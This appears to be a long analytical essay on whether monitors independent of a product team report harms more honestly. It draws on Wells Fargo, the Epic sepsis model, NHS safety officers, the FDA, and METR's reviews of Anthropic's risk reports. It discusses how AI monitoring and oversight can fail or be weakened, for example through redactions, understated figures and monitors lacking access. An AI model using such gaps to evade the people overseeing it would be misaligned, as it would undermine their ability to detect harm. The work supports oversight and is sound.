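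The experiment undermines the assumption that a reviewer becomes braver as soon as she reports to the board. The board has power over her too, and so do the colleagues she would embarrass. But the experiment doesn't show that a company should send warnings to management instead. The auditors were taking part in a study, so nobody's job was at stake. The ratings also measure only what an auditor would say, not what the listener would do. A cautious warning to directors may still do more good than a blunt one to an executive who wants to launch.

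Evidence from the financial crisis, however, seems to favor having risk chiefs report to the board rather than the chief executive. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined the shares of US banks from July 2007 to December 2008. For 85 of these banks, most of them large, the researchers knew whether the chief risk officer reported to the board or to the chief executive in 2006, before the crisis began. A dollar invested in the average bank in this group shrank to about 74 cents. After allowing for size, capital and other differences, the researchers estimated that a bank whose risk chief reported to the board kept about 24 cents more of each dollar than a bank with neither arrangement, while a bank whose risk chief reported to the chief executive kept about 28 cents less.

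Those are large differences, but only seven of the 85 banks had a risk chief who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. One or two unusual banks could have produced much of the result.

The banks also chose their own reporting lines. A cautious board might both ask to hear from the risk chief directly and refuse to buy risky mortgage securities. Its bank would do well in a crash even if the risk chief never said anything useful. Aebi and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem but found no statistical method that could remove it.

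The comparison with the other 72 banks is also odd. According to Aebi and colleagues, the vast majority of banks before the crisis had no chief risk officer, only a head of risk who usually reported to the finance chief. If many of the 72 were like that, banks with weaker risk officers did better than the six whose risk chief reported to the chief executive. Moving the risk officer closer to the top seems unlikely to have increased a bank's losses, so those six banks probably differed in other ways.

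Even a perfect study of share prices wouldn't directly show whether risk chiefs reported more honestly. The risk chiefs at all 85 banks might have given the same warnings, which some boards heeded and others ignored. A crisis is also when caution is most likely to benefit a bank. Aebi and colleagues accept that a strong risk chief may reduce a bank's returns in normal years, which makes the role hard to defend until something goes wrong.

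A smaller result was that banks with a dedicated risk committee did worse than banks without one, unless the committee met often. The researchers estimated that a committee had to meet more than six times a year before it was associated with better returns than having no committee. The average committee met four times. The same doubts about cause apply, but the difference between having a committee and using it fits the 2011 banking guidance's advice to judge independence by actions and outcomes.

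### Reporting to the head of the business

The retail division of Wells Fargo, a large US bank, set sales targets so high that its leaders expected only half of its regions to meet them. Under this pressure, staff sold customers products they didn't need and sometimes opened accounts without their permission. Between January 2011 and March 2016, the bank fired about 5,300 employees for such violations.

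The board's independent directors then investigated, using an outside law firm that conducted 100 interviews. According to Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), the division's risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, reported directly to its head, Carrie Tolstedt, and only secondarily (by a "dotted line") to the bank's central risk staff. The bank's chief risk officer depended on her for information and couldn't order the division to change anything.

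The investigators describe several occasions on which this arrangement weakened a warning:

- In 2012 a regional leader told the chief risk officer that the sales targets were unrealistic. Tolstedt later phoned her, told her not to talk to him any more, and said she needed to "toe the line".
- That July, Michael Bacon, the head of corporate security, was preparing a report for the board's audit committee. Russ Anderson questioned whether his draft made an increase in suspicious activity look "so much worse than it really is". Bacon told the bank's auditors that she often challenged the wording of such reports, and called it a classic case of minimising bad news.
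- In May 2015 the directors on the board's risk committee wanted to know how many people the whole division had dismissed. They received a figure of 230. The division had dismissed 1,327 people for sales violations in 2014 alone.

In the chatbot case, a manager shortened a memo about delusions to a concern about tone. Bacon's email describes a similar change to a real company's report to its directors. The investigators think Tolstedt and Russ Anderson probably held back information so that they could deal with the problem on their own terms, and don't think they wanted to encourage misconduct. A team that shipped a bad update might also hold back information with good intentions, and the board would still hear about the problem too late.

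But people outside the division also failed to grasp the problem. One senior member of the central risk staff knew that the division dismissed about 1,000 people a year for sales violations, and thought this was low for its size. In February 2015 the risk report to the board downgraded sales practices from a high risk to a medium one, after the chief risk officer concluded that the division had made good progress. Internal audit rated the division's processes for detecting misconduct "Effective" in 2011 and 2013, and its culture "Strong" in 2013 and 2014. The auditors reasoned that the controls worked because the bank was catching and dismissing offenders. They assessed the bonus plans mainly from documents, without interviewing the bankers affected. In July 2012 several auditors also received an email from Bacon about a "concerning trend", but they did not follow it up. One of them assumed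 that Bacon was already doing so.

These people didn't work for Tolstedt, so a separate reporting line wasn't enough. The investigators blame a culture of deference to the business divisions and a habit of treating each case separately. Some of the reassuring evidence was also the kind that would mislead the chatbot company. The chief executive relied on good customer survey results. Staff believed that no customer had been harmed, because they counted only financial harm such as fees.

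The report is limited as evidence, partly because the directors were investigating events that happened while the board was in charge. Bloxham (2017) argued in *Here’s How Wells Fargo’s Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* that they largely passed over the board's own role. The directors did criticise the board for centralising risk staff too slowly and for accepting vague plans from managers, but much more mildly than they criticised Tolstedt, who declined to be interviewed on her lawyers' advice. The report also lacks a comparison bank. Wells Fargo's managers had credited the same decentralised structure with helping the bank through the 2008 crisis, and a bank where it worked well would not have commissioned an investigation.

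Still, the documents show how a reporting line affects particular messages, which a study of share prices can't do. Wells Fargo responded by moving 4,100 risk employees from the business divisions to the central risk organisation in 2016, with another 1,100 due to move in 2017.

### A route around the manager

An employee who can't trust her manager with a warning may use a hotline. Her manager still has power over her, but the hotline can hide who sent the warning. Since 2002, US law has required public companies to have an internal system for such reports.

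*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses the largest body of evidence on these systems, nearly two million reports made to more than 1,000 US public companies and supplied by the hotline operator NAVEX Global. More than half of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment or discrimination. Another 16% concerned unethical business practices, 8% workplace safety, and under 1% accounting, the subject for which the law had originally required the systems.

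Companies that received more internal reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in use of internal reporting systems was associated with 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and 9.1% less paid in settlements. Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, interpret a high number of reports as a sign that managers are trying to deal with problems early.

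That may be right, but well-run companies may have both busier hotlines and fewer lawsuits, so a badly run company couldn't necessarily avoid lawsuits by advertising its hotline. Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines* quotes the researchers' finding that companies with weak governance, weak internal controls or very rapid growth use these systems less. The finding about rapid growth should worry AI companies in particular, since the leading ones are growing extremely fast.

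Some hotlines don't work. Eugene Soltes tested those of 250 companies, according to ProMarket, and found obstacles at a fifth of them, such as a disconnected phone line or an email address that rejected messages. Most companies responded promptly once a report got through. His study later appeared as *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020). An AI company should run the same test on its own channels, which it could do in an afternoon.

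Wells Fargo also had a hotline. Bacon's 2012 email mentioned an increase in reports to it, so employees were using it to report problems four years before the bank dropped its sales targets. The hotline got their reports past their managers, but that didn't ensure that anyone higher up would see that hundreds of separate complaints had the same cause.

### What carries over to AI monitors

None of this research concerns AI models, so applying it to them takes some inference. Gujarat's repeat readings are probably the most useful idea to borrow. At the chatbot company, a second group could reread a random fifth of the conversations the monitors had reviewed, within a week or two and without warning. If the second group kept finding harm where the monitors had found none, the company would know that both its monitors and its chatbot had a problem.

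Conversations are harder to measure than waste water, and two honest readers may disagree about whether a man is writing fiction or describing what he believes. But honest mistakes should go both ways, and the false readings in Gujarat went mostly in one direction. Suppose, with invented figures, that the two groups disagree about 100 conversations. If the monitors were more lenient in 52 of them, the disagreements look random. If they were more lenient in 90, either they are softening their findings or the two groups are using different standards, and the company should find out which.

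AI companies could also test a monitor by secretly changing the thing being monitored and seeing whether the monitor reports it. Duflo and colleagues mention this method, a theoretical proposal by Rahman, but did not use it in Gujarat. They considered repeat readings a good substitute there because pollution already varies somewhat at random. The chatbot company could follow Rahman's proposal with its fifty planted conversations. It would know the right answers in advance, so it wouldn't have to decide which of two readers was correct.

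A factory in Gujarat that paid 24,000 rupees for work worth 40,000 probably did not expect accurate readings. This is a warning for anyone who commissions outside evaluations. Even an honest evaluator who takes no fee may have little to report if she has too little time, computing power or access. A company's terms should therefore cover what a proper evaluation needs as well as who pays for it.

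Random assignment would be harder to copy in AI. The regulator in Gujarat could draw on dozens of certified audit firms for a standard task that took about three days a year at each factory. Few organisations can evaluate an advanced AI model, and each needs time to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors should stay with a client for longer than a year where learning about it is expensive. For AI, a fund or regulator might appoint an evaluator for a single three-year term, so that the company couldn't dismiss the evaluator for a bad report and the evaluator couldn't hope for a renewal.

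For monitors inside a company, the evidence supports taking the head of the shipping team out of the reporting line, but it does not support expecting that to be enough. Norman and colleagues' result suggests making reports to the board routine. If the analyst sends directors the same one-page form every month, with the same counts in the same places, reporting a bad month is less of a personal accusation than sending a special memo would be. Nobody appears to have tested this on AI monitors, but trying it would take very little effort. Wells Fargo's experience suggests that the figures should also come straight from the logs, because its directors asked for the right number and the division they were asking about gave them a different one.

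The biggest gap in the evidence concerns harms that nobody has listed in advance. Auditors in Gujarat measured a fixed list of pollutants. They knew what to look for and how to measure it, so the main question was whether they would report what they found. Someone monitoring an AI model often has to notice a kind of harm that isn't on any list. She may be more willing to report it if the team that shipped the model doesn't control her, but she has to recognise it first.

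## How much knowledge does a separate reviewer lose?

An engineer on the shipping team knows what changed in the last update, which classifier has always performed poorly on sarcasm, and why complaints rise every September. Some of this is written down, but she knows much of it only because she was there. Supporters of team monitoring argue that a monitor outside the team lacks this context and so will investigate harmless oddities and overlook real faults.

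The loss would have to be large to cancel out the benefits of separation, at least with the invented figures in the table of five steps. There, the team noticed and correctly interpreted 81% of faults (0.90 × 0.90), against 56% for separate internal monitors. But the internal monitors' warnings were passed up and acted on so much more often that their 56% could fall to 41% before the two designs tied. Outside monitors had less influence over the decision, so they would need 55% to tie with the team but had only 30%.

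Supporters of separation reply that the builders lack knowledge too. People who designed a model together tend to share assumptions about it, and they test for the faults they expect. A reviewer from outside the team may ask about something the builders never considered.

Both arguments can be right, because "distance" can refer to a monitor's place in the organisation, her access to data, or her technical skill. When the chatbot company moves its analyst under the chief risk officer, only her place in the organisation changes. She keeps her skills, and she can read the same logs unless someone cancels her login. If her work gets worse because the engineers stop copying her into emails, the company can tell them to include her again without moving her back.

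### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals are a good place to test these arguments because they eventually find out which patients became ill. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that scores patients from 0 to 100 on their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment of sepsis saves lives. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

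In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published one of several outside studies that found the model was poor at telling which hospital patients would develop sepsis. Researchers usually measure this ability by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside studies of Epic's original model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

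Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest why Epic's own results had looked better. The model used antibiotics as a predictor, but a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model was partly predicting what the doctor had just worked out. Epic had also judged the model against a non-clinical definition of sepsis. Choices like these can improve a developer's test results without helping anyone at the bedside, and the people who made them are in a poor position to notice.

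Epic released a second version in 2022 that dealt with these problems and that hospitals could tune on their own past patients. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong and colleagues then tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had all tuned it first.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
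| Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second version beat the original at every site. On the same patients, the original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Unlike the original, the second version also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only the time before clinicians seemed to suspect sepsis. Epic's figures for its second version therefore held up well. The outside criticism may have helped, though nobody can show what Epic would have done without it.

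Even so, Epic's figures left out information that hospitals needed. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set its alarm threshold at 14 and Emory at 37. Michigan would have missed more patients if it had used Emory's threshold, and it could have learned this only from its own records.

A model with a high AUC can also produce many false alarms. MetroHealth had the best AUC in the study, but only about 18 of every 1,000 analysed visits there involved sepsis. An alarm that catches 60% of those finds 11 patients. It also goes off for about 4% of the other 982, or about 39, so roughly four in five alarms are false. To catch one case of sepsis that develops within 12 hours, staff at the four systems would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts.

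The exclusions also reduce the share of sepsis patients the alarm catches. The model can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and at Michigan 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria in that hour without one. Out of 100 sepsis patients there, 30 would have no usable score, and the alarm would catch 60% of the other 70, or 42. Doctors may have recognised many of those 30 without help, but a hospital that looked only at the AUC wouldn't know the model didn't cover them.

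The Michigan researchers worked for a customer of Epic, the model's developer, so they were well outside the organisation that built it. Epic's staff presumably also had the skill to do the study. The researchers' advantage over Epic was access to the scores and to what later happened to the patients. They could discover that the model failed without knowing how it was designed, though they would have needed to know something about the design to explain why.

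Outsiders can miss problems too. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics, so they couldn't count patients whose sepsis nobody treated. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic had trained the second version on the same standard definition, Sepsis-3. A developer and an independent reviewer who share a definition can agree and both be wrong. The chatbot company would have the same problem if its separate monitors, like the shipping team, counted only the users who complained.

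### Who checks AI tools in hospitals

Many hospitals don't use this advantage. Wong and colleagues, citing a 2025 survey of US hospitals by Nong and colleagues, write that health systems commonly introduce sepsis prediction tools without validating them internally. According to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

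The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Monitoring*, which draws on discussions the institute convened among US health systems, suggests that the main obstacle is a shortage of staff and money. Most health systems don't have enough of either to monitor AI comprehensively, and most rely on manual audits and periodic reviews. Some make a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist jointly responsible for each model. This is a sensible way to combine knowledge that one person rarely has, though it doesn't settle whom the three report to.

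IHI also describes a case in which a committee outside the technical team caught a problem. A data science team had evaluated a model that predicted which heart failure patients would return to hospital, and the model's AUC was above the usual standard. The oversight committee asked how often the model was right when it flagged a patient as high-risk. Most of its high-risk flags were wrong, and nurses who get ten alerts a week for one or two real cases soon stop reading them.

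The committee probably had less technical skill than the data scientists, and there is no sign that it had better data. But it knew how staff would use the alerts, which is also a form of competence. It might not have been able to answer its own question without the data scientists. This is one anecdote, and IHI doesn't count the times a committee asked a poor question and wasted a month of the team's work. Still, the anecdote suggests that a separate reviewer can add something without understanding the model as well as its builders do.

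### One evaluator with different levels of access

METR's reviews of Anthropic allow a rough comparison, because METR did related work with very different levels of access. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, mainly through the API, the connection that outside programmers use. Mythos 5 completed some tasks that no public model had completed in METR's earlier evaluations. METR couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, and would have needed more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. It still judged that the model fitted the existing trend, and a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic supported that judgment.

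Anthropic gave METR more information and access for Mythos 5.1, released about three months later (METR, 2026). It provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one employee, and ten working days of API access with the model's reasoning visible.

The study METR published in November was much larger. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, including training metrics, computing power, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model.

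METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

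Access to the scores of unreleased models made a visible difference to this result. Those scores make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue this. Even a skilled outsider could not have plotted the unreleased models, because the public had never heard of them.

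METR still saw less than an employee might. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. A shipping team's own monitors could be refused the same information, since a company may not want its engineers to have it either.

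More access didn't remove the uncertainty. METR says that much of the evidence it couldn't publish had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it. This weakens the argument that a separate reviewer loses important context, because the reviewer loses little by not sharing the builders' understanding when the builders are unsure what the evidence means.

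### What METR found in Anthropic's own reports

METR has also reviewed risk reports that Anthropic's staff wrote about their own models. In May 2026 it criticised the section on automated research in the February report. Anthropic had surveyed employees about what its models could do, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too crude to show much about the risk. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. The report's argument also left out the danger that AI might speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it.

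METR agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence from outside the report, including its own evaluations. METR needed some skill and some non-public material to make its criticisms, but not a deep knowledge of how Anthropic builds models. A careful colleague from another department could have found the miscounted answer. Anthropic's staff presumably had everything they needed to find it, so METR most likely caught it because it read the survey without having already settled on a conclusion.

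The August report raises a different problem. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. Anthropic said in the public version that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of 2. Its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

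The wording matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at twice the earlier rate of progress, and METR thought the company's models might already have crossed it.

Anthropic had the figures and had written most of the necessary caveats itself, so this isn't a case of outsiders knowing more. METR needed access to the figures and simple arithmetic to reach 1.97. After that, the disagreement was mainly about how to describe a number close to an awkward threshold, and a company has an incentive to prefer one description, however well trained its staff are.

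METR and another group, Redwood Research, also found gaps in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, as they reported in October 2026.

The reviewers were not chosen at random in any of these reviews, and the questions changed along with the access. METR also had far more time in the autumn than in June. The comparison can't show exactly how much each extra interview or dataset helped, but it makes lack of skill an unlikely explanation for METR's difficulties in June.

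### What readers can't check

According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic removed evidence from METR's November assessment, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The public can see METR's 80% guess but not the reasons for it.

Even a colleague of the evaluators had to take their work on trust. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that Anthropic has crossed its threshold, but has to note that METR's reasons for believing AI was behind most of the continuing acceleration are missing. Cotra is skilled and about as close to the evaluators as anyone could be, so the only obstacle was access.

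A British parliamentary committee asked for more, but in a letter of 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused to give it the unredacted report or the missing information, because the material is commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White (2026) says that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions and accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The reason for secrecy is serious, particularly in a report on how quickly AI is accelerating. But METR is the only outside body that has weighed this evidence, and if it made a mistake, nobody outside Anthropic could find it. A second evaluator with the same access could check the work without making anything public.

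### Access that would match the shipping team's

Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what the company understands (Anthropic, 2026). To close that gap at the chatbot company, a separate monitor would need another way to learn what the shipping team learns just by being there.

| What the shipping team knows | What a separate monitor would need |
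|---|---|
| What changed in the update, including the reward | A record of every change, sent automatically before release |
| How the old version behaved | Earlier conversations, and the old version available to test |
| Which tests went badly | Full results, including from tests the team abandoned |
| Which alerts are usually false | Past alerts, with what reviewers decided about each |
| What worries the engineers | A place at launch meetings and permission to talk to anyone |

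The word "automatically" is important because a monitor who has to request documents must first know that they exist. The analyst wouldn't have asked for a memo on the new reward, because she didn't know the reward had changed. Outside evaluators have a worse version of this problem when a company limits them to selected records and staff. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the company's report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. A reviewer in that position can test the report's argument but will struggle to discover what the company left out.

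She should also have evidence that the shipping team may not look at, such as support forms, complaints from relatives, and follow-up interviews with users who agree to them. These are the closest thing a chatbot company has to a hospital's record of who became ill. Without them, a separate monitor would be studying the same dashboard as the team, with less knowledge than the team has.

The analyst would still miss some knowledge, because engineers form hunches that they never write down, and the analyst will hear fewer of them over time. A company could reduce this loss by moving people between the shipping team and the monitoring unit every couple of years, as long as nobody reviews their own recent work. But sitting near the engineers doesn't guarantee that knowledge gets passed on either. In 2026, one internal team at OpenAI saw early signs of an attack, but the leaders handling the response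 didn't learn of their significance.

Giving a separate reviewer access is easier than finding one with the necessary skill, because few people have that skill and AI companies want to hire them. During METR's November study, one member of its team had been discussing a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Any evaluator skilled enough for the job will probably face similar temptations, and so will an internal monitor whose former colleagues want her back.

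The chatbot company could measure how much knowledge its separate monitors lack. It could have the analyst and an engineer from the shipping team each judge the same 40 alerts without conferring, then have someone else investigate all of them thoroughly. Wherever the engineer was right and the analyst was wrong, the company would give the analyst the documents the engineer had relied on and ask her to judge the alert again. If she then gets it right, she needed better access; if not, she needs training or a colleague who knows more about machine learning. The alerts that she got right and the engineer got wrong would show what the shipping team has stopped noticing.

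## Does a separate monitor have the power to make anyone act? Evidence from medicine

Suppose the chatbot company's analyst has the skill and access to see that the update feeds delusions, and she reports it honestly. The head of the shipping team can still read her report and keep the update. In the invented table of five steps, more than a third of the warnings that separate internal monitors escalated led to no action. The analyst lacks what bank regulators call influence, and a better dashboard won't give it to her.

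Medicine has tried several ways of giving monitors the power to make someone act. In England, a hospital is supposed to get a clinician's signature before it uses a new computer system. At the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), one office monitored drugs on sale and advised the office that had approved them. English hospitals now let a patient's family call in a second team of clinicians.

### A signature before launch

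England has two standards for the safety of health IT. DCB0129 covers the companies that make a system, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that use it. Both require a clinical safety officer, who must be a senior clinician with a current professional registration, according to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* (NHS England is the national body that leads the health service there.)

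Suppose a hospital wants an AI tool that listens to consultations and writes up the notes. The manufacturer's officer starts a hazard log, which lists each way the tool could hurt a patient. For example, it might drop the word "not" from a doctor's instruction not to take aspirin. The officer judges how likely and how serious each hazard is, and what would reduce it, such as making the doctor check the notes before saving them. The manufacturer then sets out its argument and evidence in a safety case, the kind of document that OpenAI has asked outside assessors to examine. An accuracy test like the ones researchers ran on Epic's sepsis model would be only part of that evidence. Safety cases began in the nuclear industry. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* contrasts them with a checklist approach, in which a manufacturer that follows the technical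 standards can assume its product is safe.

The hospital's own officer then assesses the tool again, because a tool that works in a quiet clinic may get people's words wrong in a crowded emergency department. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) explains that every hospital has to do this itself, even if a neighbouring hospital has already assessed the same product. Both standards also apply to changes after launch, so an update like the chatbot's would need a new assessment.

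The officer works for the organisation whose system she is judging. Its senior managers have overall responsibility for the system and may also want it running by next month. But she also answers to her profession. A nurse or doctor who signs off a dangerous system could in principle lose the right to practise, and her employer can't protect her from that. Safehand (2025), a consultancy in this field, writes that the need for a registered clinician's approval adds "a very personal sense of jeopardy". This is a practitioner's impression, not a study's finding, but it makes sense. A monitor at an AI company has no equivalent professional registration to lose.

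An officer also has to hear about changes in time. One east London health trust, ELFT (2022), puts its officer on the board that reviews system changes, hazard logs and safety events. On a similar board, the chatbot company's analyst would have heard about the new reward.

On paper, the officer can block a system by refusing to sign. Oskrochi and colleagues write that an NHS organisation must not buy a system without the manufacturer's safety case, or start using it without a safety case of its own.

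### Systems that never reach the officer

Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England early in 2025 to find out whether they follow these rules. By June, 204 had replied, and 178 of those reported a total of 14,747 systems in use, counting a product once for each organisation that uses it.

Among the systems with usable records, 17.3% had both safety cases, about 13% had only one, and 70.1% had neither. At a typical hospital trust, about a quarter of the systems had both. Thirteen organisations reported both for every system they ran, including one with 50 systems, so full compliance is possible for an organisation with more than a few systems.

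These figures are counts of documents, which are an imperfect guide to safety. Some systems without a safety case may be harmless, and having one doesn't guarantee safety, since some organisations barely adapt a template or borrow another organisation's assessment. The respondents also disagreed about what counts as a system, with some trusts listing three and one listing 1,115. Oskrochi and colleagues think the low counts mean the true gap is probably wider than the one they measured.

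In most cases nobody seems to have asked the safety officer, and the results don't suggest that managers were routinely overruling their officers. One organisation said it didn't request the manufacturer's safety case when it bought a system. Another began its safety process in 2022 and applied it only to new systems and upgrades. *The NHS's digital blind spot* (Grimes and Oskrochi, 2025) describes well-meaning clinicians who bring in new technology without understanding the safety requirements or their own legal duties. The paper was written after NHS England sent out a letter about AI tools that listen to consultations.

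Many of the unassessed systems are old. A council of clinical safety officers has argued that a system with years of trouble-free use probably carries less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues counter with QRISK2, which estimates a patient's risk of heart disease. Coding errors in one supplier's version gave wrong results for seven years and affected at least 260,000 people. A lack of reported problems may only mean that nobody was in a position to see the harm, as with the chatbot's satisfied users.

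The standards have less legal force than "must not" implies. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, organisations must "have regard to" the current versions, which is weaker than having to comply. A legal change that took effect in July 2025 allows binding standards, and another in February 2026 allows them to bind IT suppliers too. NHS England will probably use these powers when it revises the standards. Nobody monitors compliance centrally at present, and NHS England's 2025 focus groups consistently called enforcement insufficient.

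NHS England consulted the public on the revision from 29 June to 11 September 2026. It asked whether to keep the officer at all, whether experienced people without a professional registration should qualify, and whether officers need protected time. Letting engineers qualify would help with the shortage of skilled people. But they would lack the second loyalty that comes with registration, unless another professional body could discipline them.

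The officers have very little time. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, from August 2026, summarises a follow-up analysis of the same survey. The average trust reported 107 systems and had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time officers, or about 80 systems per full-time officer. Most officers fit the work around another job, and their training typically takes 9 to 12 hours. At 11 organisations, the role belonged to a senior leader, such as the chief nurse or the chief clinical information officer. The researchers worry that these leaders have the least time for it. A chief clinical information officer may also have championed a system they are supposed to judge.

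An AI company could avoid the most common of these failures by making its release software require the monitor's signature. The software would block a new version from going to users until she had entered her approval, just as many companies' software blocks code that fails an automatic test, so the shipping team couldn't go ahead without asking her. She would need enough staff to keep up, or the team would have good reason to complain about the delay. Small changes could go through a lighter check. NHS England's focus groups supported a similar tiered system for health IT.

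Requiring a signature before launch also doesn't address a fault that appears three weeks later. The focus groups identified monitoring after launch as another weak part of the standards. One remedy would be for the approval to expire unless the analyst renewed it after a week and then every month. The company would then have to produce evidence to keep the update running, rather than the analyst having to produce evidence to remove it.

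### Advice without a decision

Merck withdrew the arthritis painkiller Vioxx in September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. At a congressional hearing that November, critics alleged that the FDA had been too slow to act on evidence from 2001. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, then examined how the FDA dealt with drugs already on sale.

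GAO's *Drug Safety* (2006) describes two offices. The Office of Drug Safety looked for signs that approved drugs were dangerous and gave advice. The Office of New Drugs approved drugs and decided what to do if one turned out to be dangerous, so the people who had judged a drug safe enough to sell also judged whether they had been wrong.

The safety office had 106 staff, compared with 715 in the approving office. It and its predecessors had eight directors in ten years, four of them acting. Its main surveillance division completed about 600 analyses in the 2004 financial year, but the approving office requested 71% of them and the division initiated only 7% itself. Drug companies' fees covered more than half of the approving office's spending, under a law that also set goals for how quickly the FDA should decide on new drugs. The agency had no established criteria for when to act on a warning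 about a drug already on the market.

It is reasonable to let the approving office decide, because its doctors knew the disease, the other treatments and the drug's benefits, while the safety office concentrated on harm across the population. A safety office with sole control might withdraw too many drugs, which can hurt patients who have nothing else to take. Someone has to weigh the harm against the benefit, but it doesn't have to be the person who approved the drug.

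In one of GAO's cases, the two offices disagreed about Arava, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis. In 2002 the approving office asked for an analysis of liver damage in people taking the drug. The safety staff concluded that the risk outweighed the benefit and recommended withdrawing it. The head of the responsible approving division objected to their making any recommendation, because he considered that his office's job. When a committee of outside experts met to discuss Arava in March 2003, the division presented its own analysis and did not let the safety staff present theirs.

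The division thought the safety staff had counted some cases that weren't acute liver failure and had wrongly blamed Arava for others. The division may have been right. GAO didn't judge the science, and doctors still prescribe the drug. But the committee could have weighed these criticisms better if it had heard from both sides.

In the second case, an epidemiologist in the safety office found a link between antidepressants and suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children. The approving office thought the drug companies had classified the incidents inconsistently, and wanted outside experts to review them first. The epidemiologist agreed that more analysis would be valuable but said it would take several more months. He proposed that in the meantime the FDA discourage doctors from treating childhood depression with any of the drugs except one. In February 2004 the approving office kept him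 from presenting his findings to the advisory committees. The directors of the approving office and of the FDA's drug centre later told GAO this had been a mistake.

Under his proposal, a regulator can take a temporary precaution based on evidence it doubts is good enough for a final ruling. The chatbot company could likewise return users to the old version while engineers and analysts argue about the forty conversations.

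Delay also mattered with Bextra, another painkiller. In March 2004 the safety office recommended a boxed warning, the most serious kind a US prescription drug can carry. It had found that serious skin reactions were 8 to 13 times as common with Bextra as with similar drugs. The approving division disagreed, asked for another analysis, and accepted the recommendation about five months later. The next year the FDA asked the manufacturer to withdraw Bextra, partly because of the skin reactions.

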